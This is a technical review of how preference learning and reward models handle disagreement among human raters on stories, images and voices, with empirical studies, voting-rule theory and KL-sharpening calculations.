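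Repeated ratings do not separate taste from lasting differences in criteria or expertise, because all three lead a person to rate particular items consistently higher or lower. Researchers need other designs to separate them, such as changing the instructions or comparing groups with different training. A rater's harshness matters less for preference learning because it lowers the ratings of both captions in a pair equally, leaving the preference between them unchanged.

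### Shared and private taste in pictures and voices

Experts on facial attractiveness had long suggested that people largely share the same standards. In *Once more*, Hönekopp (2006) argued that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, a measure of panel reliability that can be high in a large panel even when individual judges agree little. In three experiments with varied faces and raters, he found that private taste influenced ratings about as much as shared taste. His "beholder index" is private taste's share of the variance due to private and shared taste combined, excluding noise, so 0.5 means that the two are equally strong.

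Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women followed their own taste, and the variation in their ratings split as follows.

| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
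|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Judge-by-item (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Judge (general harshness) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Residual (noise) | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The beholder index, which measures how much of the raters' taste is private rather than shared, was 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces. If the women had rated everything only once, noise would have counted as private taste, and the index would have been about 0.81 for the artworks and 0.50 for the faces.

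The other women were told to ignore their own taste and rate what people in general would like. This lowered the index only to 0.68 for artworks and 0.27 for faces. Developers who tell labellers to judge for a typical user may therefore still get ratings that depend a good deal on the labellers' own taste, or on their differing guesses about other people's taste.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar contrast across five kinds of image. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) used that experiment's data to calculate how closely one person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for the outsides of buildings and 0.31 for artworks. *The interplay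 of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) puts the agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art.

These figures count noise as disagreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the beholder index. But noise doesn't explain why people agreed more about faces than about art, because each person's own responses were about equally consistent for every kind of image. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while responses to art and buildings depend more on individual experience.

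That explanation did not fully hold for voices. Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate 330 recordings of singing and speech twice, and expected the most agreement about lullabies, less about pop and the least about opera. Agreement was 0.51 for lullabies, 0.49 for opera and 0.40 for pop. The shares could also be different for jokes and stories, since all of these experiments used pictures or sound.

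The proportions also depend on which items the researchers choose. Leder and colleagues selected both well-liked and less-liked images, because equally popular ones would leave little shared taste to measure. Similarly, a test of closely matched pairs will make readers seem more divided than they are about captions in general, and a test of clear-cut pairs will make them seem more united.

### The accuracy ceiling

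Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 70% of readers prefer caption A to caption B, the best guess about a new reader is A, which will be right 70% of the time. No predictor can do better without information about that reader. For a whole test set, the accuracy ceiling is the average share of readers in the majority. If half the pairs split 70–30 and half split 90–10, the ceiling is 80%.

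The rate at which two people agree is a poor estimate of the highest accuracy a model can reach. If 70% of readers prefer one caption in a pair, two randomly chosen readers will pick the same caption only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always picks the more popular caption will match a reader's choice 70% of the time. A model that gets 65% on many such pairs agrees with readers more often than they agree with one another, and it can still improve.

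The highest score a model can reach also depends on how researchers combine labels. If 70% of readers prefer caption A, it would win 78% of majority votes among three readers and 98% among 25. The same model could therefore score 70% against individual readers and 98% against majority votes of 25. The higher score is a poor measure of how many readers would have preferred the other caption.

When readers choose A over B 70% of the time, a model with information about each reader's taste may be able to predict their choices with more than 70% accuracy, depending on why they split. If 70% of readers always choose A and the rest always choose B, the model could be right every time. If every reader chooses A at random 70% of the time, the information doesn't help. Asking each reader twice would distinguish these cases, because everyone would repeat their answer in the first and only 58% would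 in the second.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that people's first and second ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62, while different people's ratings correlated at 0.37. That gap gives a sense of how much room there can be for predictions tailored to each person. For judgements of gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, which leaves much less individual variation to predict.

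A good model can predict a person's choices better than that person's earlier answers do. A reader who picks A nine times in ten will repeat her previous choice 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 90% of the time.

### Criteria and expertise

Differences in criteria would be easier to resolve if people could fully write their criteria down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. The researchers gathered 317 million judgements, including prizes, editors' picks and Reddit votes, on 2.8 million texts. Automated methods proposed criteria that might explain these judgements, then programs and AI judges scored the texts on those criteria. The researchers compared the judgements predicted from these scores with those predicted by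 a model trained on the texts themselves.

In predicting upvotes on Reddit stories, the written criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the full model. Guessing would get 50%, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's improvement over chance. Removing misleading signals from the data lowered the full model's figure towards 73%, which suggests that some of the gap had little to do with quality. The criteria did better on Reddit jokes, capturing about 85% of the improvement, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

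When two people examined texts that the full model rated highly but the criteria did not, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but had trouble describing these qualities in more detail. Labelling guidelines for stories may also name qualities without describing them in detail. If a rubric lists "a surprising ending", each labeller still has to decide what counts as surprising.

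Expertise can change which qualities people reward. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, poets and students ranked haiku very differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a related pattern with stories. It trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from features of the text, then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most to them. Most general readers fell into the same group, while literature students were spread across both. The sorting used only readers' judgements, not their stated expertise. But the readers came from different datasets, so differences between the stories could have contributed to the pattern.

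### Trying to imitate nine experts

Knowing that someone is an expert doesn't make their scores easy to predict. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a language model score business proposals as particular experts would. Three of the nine experts were researchers in natural language processing, with an average of eight years' experience, and six were IT professionals, with an average of just under six. Automated systems had written the proposals from patents, and the experts had rated them on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. The test sets contained 438 proposals in total.

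Each expert also filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each dimension, and why they scored some example proposals as they did. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

With only a description of the task, the model matched the experts' scores 16% of the time on average. Adding a few of an expert's scores to the prompt raised this to 27%, and fine-tuning the model on that expert's scores raised it to 33%. Model editing, which changes selected parts of a model to insert new knowledge, reached 29% when the researchers gave it the expert's background. The match rate varied widely between experts. Before any adaptation, it was 34% for one expert and only 2% for another.

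Telling the model more about an expert's reasoning usually made it less accurate. When the researchers added the expert's stated criteria to the editing input, average accuracy fell from 29% to 26%. When they also added the explanations of example scores, it fell to 24%. In both cases, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and improved for only one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit criteria they can't fully express. They also note that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some of their explanations may be rationalisations. The editing technique may also be part of the problem, because most earlier work used such methods to change facts rather than styles of judgement. Even with example scores, its gains were uneven. The first example raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. The best result, 25.4%, came with six examples, and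 adding more brought no steady improvement. The gains also depended on which example was used, with single examples adding between 2.5 and 8.0 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months after the original scoring. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The researchers treat this as evidence that expert judgement changes over time. But ordinary noise would also move scores in both directions, and at least a third round would be needed to distinguish it from a lasting change. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, which is consistent with a very small sample.

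The model's accuracy also varied by dimension. Across experts and rounds of editing, it averaged 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the easier dimensions depend mainly on the text, while the harder ones require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size fits this explanation badly, because a proposal's text rarely shows how large a market is, and they say elsewhere that judging it often requires outside knowledge.

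Some of these results are hard to interpret because only exact matches count as correct. A model that ranked every proposal as an expert did but scored each one a point too high would get 0%, even though the two differed only in how harshly they scored. The study also used few experts and a single base model, which limits how far its results apply. Still, accuracy fell after stated criteria were added, which is a good reason to test written guidelines before relying on them.

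### Items that people dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined whether automated scores follow human ratings when many people judge the same text. They collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing or ideas. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. The researchers also chose ten pairs of responses per prompt and asked 25 people which response in each pair was better and by how much, giving another 12,500 ratings.

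One study compared people's average ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, including GPT-4o. It also tested 56 language models, scoring each response by the probability the model assigned to it. It then repeated the comparison on subsets of responses with similar average quality and, separately, on subsets that people disagreed about most. For single responses, it measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when ratings are spread evenly across the scale.

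The correlation between automated and human scores fell substantially in both subsets, for ratings and for pairs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models are poorly calibrated when several answers are comparably good or people's preferences differ. They warn that a reward model may score one answer well above another that people like just as much on average, and training would then favour the first without good reason.

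Part of the fall in correlation would happen even if the models were no worse on these items, because correlations shrink when the responses being compared have similar ratings. If a reward model's scores correlate with human averages at 0.50 across all responses, the correlation would drop to about 0.28 in a subset with half the spread in those averages, under standard assumptions and with no change in the size of the model's errors. Human averages are also less precise for disputed responses because the individual ratings vary more. The experiment shows that automated scores track small differences poorly, but it doesn't establish that disagreement itself makes the models less accurate.

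Comparing scores with average ratings also hides disagreement among readers. A poem that half the readers rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same average as one that everybody rates 3. A reward model that gave both poems a 3 would match the human averages perfectly without showing that half the readers loved one of them. Because the dataset relies on many people rather than repeated ratings by the same people, it can't show how much of the disagreement is private taste.

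### Learning one person's taste

A reward model can use private taste only if it has information about whose taste to predict. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to make 100 choices each between two texts of about 150 words. The texts included extracts from novels, poems and Reddit stories, and some passages by AI models. The researchers then trained a separate small language model on each person's choices. These models predicted the same person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy when trained on 90 choices, and about 70% when trained on only 15.

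The best model of the group's majority votes reached 67.7%, eight points below the personal models. This difference does not measure the benefit of personalisation, because one model was predicting majority votes and the others were predicting individual choices. Majority votes should be easier for a general model to predict, since they cancel out some individual mistakes, so the personal models probably did learn something about individual taste. Scoring a general model on the same individual choices would have been a better test.

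People's descriptions of their own taste were much less useful. Participants answered survey questions about their favourite genres, why they read and what they valued in a text. Their answers were somewhat informative, but models that used them didn't reliably predict choices better than models trained on one person's choices alone. A chatbot that asks new users what they like to read may learn less than one that shows them a few pairs of passages.

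Images offer a better test of whether personalisation recovers private taste. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) built a system that starts with a crowd's preferences and adjusts them for one person. Six existing AI models rate each image, and the system extracts several hundred numbers from their ratings and internal states, and from three image encoders. For each crowd member, it then works out how much weight to give each number when predicting that person's ratings. Averaging these weights across people gives a model of the crowd, and the differences between people's weights show how tastes tend to vary.

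When a new person rates a few images, the system moves the weights from the crowd's average towards that person's ratings, mainly in directions in which other people's tastes already differ. It therefore doesn't have to learn the person's taste from ten ratings alone. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings of images the system hadn't used to learn each person's taste.

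| Information about the person | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| None, crowd model only | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| Crowd model and 10 personal ratings | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| Crowd model and 100 personal ratings | 0.676 | 0.627 |
| 100 personal ratings, no crowd model | 0.606 | 0.554 |

A person's 100 ratings raised the correlation by about 0.04 for photographs and 0.21 for artworks. The larger gain for art fits the earlier evidence that private taste matters more for art. Jadhav and colleagues also checked that the improvement depended on whose ratings were used. When they replaced a person's ratings of photographs with another person's ratings of the same images, the correlation fell by 0.051.

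So personalisation recovers some private taste, though probably not all of it. The limit depends on how consistently people would rate the same artwork twice. In Leder and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between people's first and second ratings of the abstract artworks was 0.71. If the people in this test were equally consistent, a perfect predictor could reach roughly 0.84, the square root of 0.71. The system reached 0.627. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different artworks and rating scales.

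*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that a personalised model outperformed general reward models for new users once it had 15 image ratings from each. The personalised model also predicted the population's average ratings better, so some of its advantage may come from being a better general model.

Personalisation also depends on the people who supplied the training data. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their system skews predictions towards majority taste and works least well for users unlike any of its raters. Someone with unusual taste in art would have to rate many more images to correct for this, and they tested the system with no more than 100.

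## Theory: what one reward does to a divided audience

Most reward models learn from the pooled choices of many labellers, with no information about who is reading. Two mathematical results describe how this affects the reward model's ranking of outputs, and how strongly training favours the top-ranked output, when tastes differ.

### Ranking by average win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's taste or private reading of the instructions. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count. This voting rule scores each output by how often a random reader prefers it to another output picked at random.

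Suppose 51% of readers rank story A over B over C, and 49% rank B over C over A. The last column gives the scores that best fit these readers' choices, with C set to zero.

| Story | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 1.51 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | 0 |

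The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. It also overestimates how many readers prefer B to A. The gap of 0.71 between their rewards implies that 67% do, but the actual share is 49%.

In each comparison, training pushes a story's score up if readers choose it more often than the formula predicts, and down if they choose it less often. These pushes cancel out when every story's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A story with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, because the formula gives it better odds against every third story and better than even odds against the lower-scoring one. This proves that the scores rank the stories in the same order as their actual win rates.

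The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a version in which some outputs appear in comparisons more often than others. They trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

B is a defensible winner. Every reader ranks it first or second, while 49% rank A last. An editor with room for one story might well print B. But as Halpern and colleagues explain, the classic complaint about Borda count is that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

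Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. Each option had a stated value from 0 to 1, and everyone agreed with the values below 0.8. Above that point, half the people valued an option at twice its stated value and the other half valued it at zero. These divisive options had the highest average value. But the learned scores closely followed Borda count, which puts them level with options that everyone values at only about 0.35 to 0.45.

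Pooling does not harm the ranking when the differences between people are about the same for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in this case, ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average value. Fiction probably breaks this condition often, because an experimental story is likely to divide readers more than a conventional one.

The ranking also depends on which other outputs are in the data. Without story C, A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 49%, so A moves into first place even though no reader has changed their mind. C may have been included only because the language model happened to write it. Halpern and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that adding near-duplicates of one answer can shift the scores of the others. Language models produce many near-duplicates. One proposed fix gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble many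 others. It needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and for stories that is a matter of judgement. Two stories with the same plot and different narrators could count as near-duplicates or as different works.

Labellers can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the win rates would be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, and their favourite would win.

### Disputes over the voting rule

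*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this worry is overstated because developers usually collect only one label per pair. It proves that, under this condition, an output that beats every other output in the data gets the highest score.

However, the guarantee covers only the collected labels, which may not reflect what most readers prefer. Suppose a different random reader judges each of the three pairs in the example. B is still the most likely winner, since it wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, while A wins both of its comparisons 26% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, each story wins once and the reward model scores all three equally.

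Xiao and colleagues also consider collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many rivals each one beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce labels to majority votes. But this makes a 51–49 split look identical to a 99–1 split in the training data, so the reward model cannot learn that a story was divisive.

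Borda count therefore results from how developers set up the training, and they can choose another rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that correspond to different voting rules in *Differential Voting*. Another option is a maximal lottery, a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery spreads its probability over all three. In the example, A narrowly beats both rivals, so the lottery would choose A every time and the 49% would always get the story they like least.

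Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, a developer can't tell a population that is indifferent between two outputs from one split evenly between passionate supporters of each. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the different types of taste. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, similarly argue for collecting preferences among three options instead of two.

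### How training sharpens a preference

A ranking doesn't necessarily make a model repetitive, because the model could still write the second-ranked story nearly as often as the first. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates how often it would write the second story if training reached its optimum.

Take two stories, with a share p of readers preferring A to B. With only one pair to fit, the reward model can match p exactly, which makes the gap between the two scores log(p / (1 − p)). The ideal tuned model, as before, weights each story's original probability by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Dividing A's new probability by B's gives

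new odds of A = original odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the readers' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 60% of readers prefer story A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to write either story before training, its odds of writing A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A about 98% of the time.

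| Readers who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The two results compound each other. In the three-story example, B's score is 0.71 above A's. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal tuned model writes B about 1,200 times as often as A, the story most readers prefer. If the data had contained only A and B, the model would have written A 60% of the time.

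Sharpening can help when raters make mistakes. If every reader prefers A but chooses the other option by mistake 40% of the time, a model that writes A 98% of the time serves them all. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of helpful and harmless replies, and that much of this may be random error. But training sharpens settled differences in taste just as much, because the scores don't distinguish them from mistakes.

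### A separate control for variety

The KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many outputs, and it penalises outputs that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own setting. α controls the reward for entropy and β controls the pull towards the original model. The optimum becomes

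new odds of A = (original odds of A)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. In the 60–40 example with β at 0.1, raising α to 0.2 cuts A's share from 98% to 88%. At α = 1 it falls to 60%, the same as the share of readers who prefer A.

The α that matches readers' shares exactly also flattens the original model's distribution, which weakens its tendency to write fluent text. Suppose the original model was a million times likelier to write a fluent sentence than a garbled one. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, that advantage shrinks to a factor of about four, and keeping the text readable depends almost entirely on the reward model. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with values of α between the two extremes.

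They compared their method with raising the temperature, the usual way to get more variety from a finished model. A higher temperature makes each next word less predictable, but a few bad words can ruin a text. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, a DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it used more names but also produced strings of nonsense. Their method, with α at twice β, increased variety about as much and did much less damage to the text.

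For a broader test, the researchers tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which gave nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine. Compared with sampling methods that block very unlikely words, it was best in six.

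They also used mathematics problems, where varied attempts help if only one has to be correct. The table shows how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

| Method | Hard problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8% | 85.3% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1.1β | 58.3% | 81.1% |

With a single attempt at each hard problem, DPO was slightly ahead, at 1.4% to 1.2%. Soft Preference Learning's advantage on hard problems also became less clear when every method used min-p sampling, which blocks unlikely words. DPO then did best on the hard GSM8K problems, while Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems from a more difficult set. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with higher α were less overconfident than the DPO model and about as accurate.

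These experiments show that separating the two settings can increase variety with less loss of quality. They don't show that readers with minority tastes got stories they liked better, because an AI judge or an automatic similarity measure scored the diversity tests. Rewarding entropy can also be hard to get right. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that a standard entropy term made pilot training so unstable that the model deteriorated after about 70 steps.

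### Why stories suffer more than refusals

If 95% of labellers prefer a refusal over instructions for a weapon, a developer wants the model to refuse every time, so sharpening helps. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which does little harm here.

With stories, the minority preference is usually as legitimate as the majority one. If readers split 60–40 between a quiet ending and a violent one, a model has no reason to write the quiet ending 98% of the time. The splits may also be closer, and sharpening changes close splits most. At β = 0.1, a 55–45 preference gains 33 percentage points, while a 95–5 preference can gain only five.

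Even the remedies can conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output, with a wide range serving as a sign of hidden context. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful reply for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The best version of their method, which scored each reply by the bottom of its predicted range, cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

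That caution makes sense when a low score from some labellers means danger. In fiction, it would penalise the stories that divide readers. A developer could instead use the same predicted ranges to find and keep divisive stories, but would need a different rule for choosing among them.

### How far real training follows the theory

Developers stop training long before it reaches the optimum, so the percentages above are limits. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the odds between two outputs changes linearly during training. Stopping early weakens the effect, but in the 60–40 example, a model that stops halfway to the optimum on this scale still writes the favourite 88% of the time.

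The starting model matters too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a story the original model rarely wrote stays rare after ideal training, whatever the value of β, even if readers like it as much as the alternatives. But training can also increase variety. If the original model wrote B 58 times as often as A, and 60% of readers prefer A, then tuning with β at 0.1 makes the two about equally common. This may be one reason DPO made the output more varied in an experiment with cartoon captions.

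GX-Chen and colleagues tested ordinary training on creative prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model. With one standard algorithm, the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error. Variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192, while variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514. This effect is much milder than the near-total concentration in the table of splits.

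They also tried adjusting the scores so that, at the optimum, every output above a quality threshold would be equally likely. The better of two versions raised the number of distinct answers to 4.62 and did better on a separate reward model, but variety in meaning stayed at 0.193.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues think it does, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss to the usual form of the divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes it to maximising the average score. The formula supports this explanation, because weakening the penalty makes the favourite more dominant. GX-Chen and colleagues add that switching to the opposite form of the divergence does not solve the problem by itself, since the strength of the penalty and the scale of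 the scores matter more. Slocum and colleagues are still right that a single setting is a crude control, because strengthening the penalty also keeps the model closer to where it started.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the drawback of this penalty on tasks with checkable answers. With the penalty weight β at 0.3, a model kept its diversity on one planning task, scoring 0.93 after starting at 0.91, and found a correct solution within eight attempts 83% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, while a method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training reached 82%.

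Treating stories as two or three fixed options is a bigger simplification. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with observing that an election has a set list of candidates, while a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes as developers collect data. Almost no two readers will judge the same pair of stories, so the reward model has to estimate most win rates from similar texts and can't score each output independently of the others, as the theory assumes. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to weighing a fixed set of features can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on which is better.

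The formula still roughly works if A and B stand for kinds of story, such as comic and tragic, as long as the stories within each kind have similar scores. When the scores vary, the theory predicts that the output will also narrow within each kind, for example towards the comic stories that the reward model scores highest.

Prompts can partly solve this problem. If a user asks for a bleak story with no moral, that taste is no longer hidden context, and the reward model can learn a separate ranking for such requests. In the three-story example, if the prompt identified A's supporters, the reward model could rank A first for them and B first for everyone else. This works only if the labellers who judge bleak stories either enjoy them or can guess what people who enjoy them would choose. Users also have to be able to describe what they want, and in Chung and colleagues' study, survey answers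 about reading taste were a poor substitute for actual choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a user's taste and feeds it to both the reward model and the language model, so the user doesn't have to describe it.

Neither approach removes the sharpening. Readers who ask for bleak stories will also disagree with each other, and when β is 0.1, a 60–40 split within that group still results in the majority's favourite getting 98% of the probability.

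## Tests of reward models and AI judges on fixed texts

The theory of preference training assumes that a reward model's scores reflect what readers like. Researchers can test this assumption without training a language model. They take pairs of existing texts, find out which text in each pair people preferred, and have a reward model or an AI judge choose between the two. Its accuracy is the share of pairs where it agrees with people, so random guessing would get about 50%.

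These tests cost little to run, and anyone can rerun them when a new model comes out. Their scores are easy to misread, though, because they depend on who supplied the preferences and how the researchers picked the pairs. Disagreement among readers also limits the highest possible accuracy, and that limit varies between tests, so 70% could be a weak result on one set of stories and nearly the best possible on another.

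### Creative writing with the mistakes removed

*Beyond Correctness*, by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether judges can pick the better of two texts when neither has obvious mistakes. Two creative-writing instructors drafted briefs for 51 kinds of writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken old refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.

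An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers then formed 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The pairs cover 51 kinds of writing, some of which are only loosely creative, such as meeting minutes and product manuals.

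Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%, and fourteen AI judges did about as badly, averaging 53.9%. The researchers conclude that current preference learning mainly teaches models to detect errors. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 81.8%, and the researchers suggest that judging creative work may require such reasoning.

The individual results give much weaker support to that suggestion.

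| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

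The 81.8% score comes from one generative model in one language. The average across all three generative models and both languages is 64.6%, which cuts the lead over standard reward models from 29 points to 12. In English, the best standard model did as well as the second-best generative one. Two generative models of the same size that both reason before answering differ by 25 points in English, so something other than reasoning must account for most of that gap. Among the AI judges, the researchers found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, scored 68.7%.

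AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure to pick the better poem shows little about preference learning for prose. Its English results are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma, a model from another developer that is almost four times its size, in all eight genres and on average. One row is probably a copying error, since such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Leaving out both rows raises the average for standard reward models only to 54.7%, so the general finding still holds. However, the claim that these models are statistically indistinguishable from guessing is wrong for at least RM-Mistral, whose score of 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is more than eight standard errors above 50%.

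### Swings between genres

Many judges did well in one genre and badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred English poem 80% of the time but the preferred English script only 35% of the time. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8%. The researchers see this as evidence that judges rely on brittle rules of thumb for each genre.

Some of these genres contain very few pairs. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about 11 pairs. If so, AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine. With so few pairs, a judge that guesses at random will often score below 35% or above 65%. The English script genre seems to have about 23 pairs, which still gives a standard error of about ten percentage points.

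On the scripts, though, 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%, or about four of 23 pairs. A judge guessing at random would score that low about once in 770 attempts. The AI judges seem to have shared a preference that the annotators didn't have.

The annotators and the AI judges may simply have used different criteria. The annotators' guidelines for scripts covered stage directions, sound effects and props. Under their general rubric, responses lost marks for beginning every paragraph with a subheading or using "quantum" outside science. The AI judges were asked only to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. A fairer test would have given the AI judges the annotators' guidelines, or compared them with readers who hadn't seen any guidelines.

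### Whose preferences the labels record

Only four people annotated the English texts, after eight hours of training that included discussing their disagreements over practice examples. This training probably made their scores more consistent, but it also means the English half of the test measures how well a judge matches one small group with a shared rubric.

Three annotators scored each response, and a pair qualified if at least two of them favoured the same text. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because at least two annotators must agree whenever all three have a preference. The rule therefore excludes a pair only when some annotators gave both texts the same score. A pair that divided them two to one could still enter the test, and a judge that picked the text the third annotator preferred would lose a point.

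The researchers also required the two scores to differ by at least one point, which probably removed more doubtful pairs. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.91 and the rejected ones 1.60. The low accuracy therefore can't be explained by pairs that the annotators thought were almost equally good.

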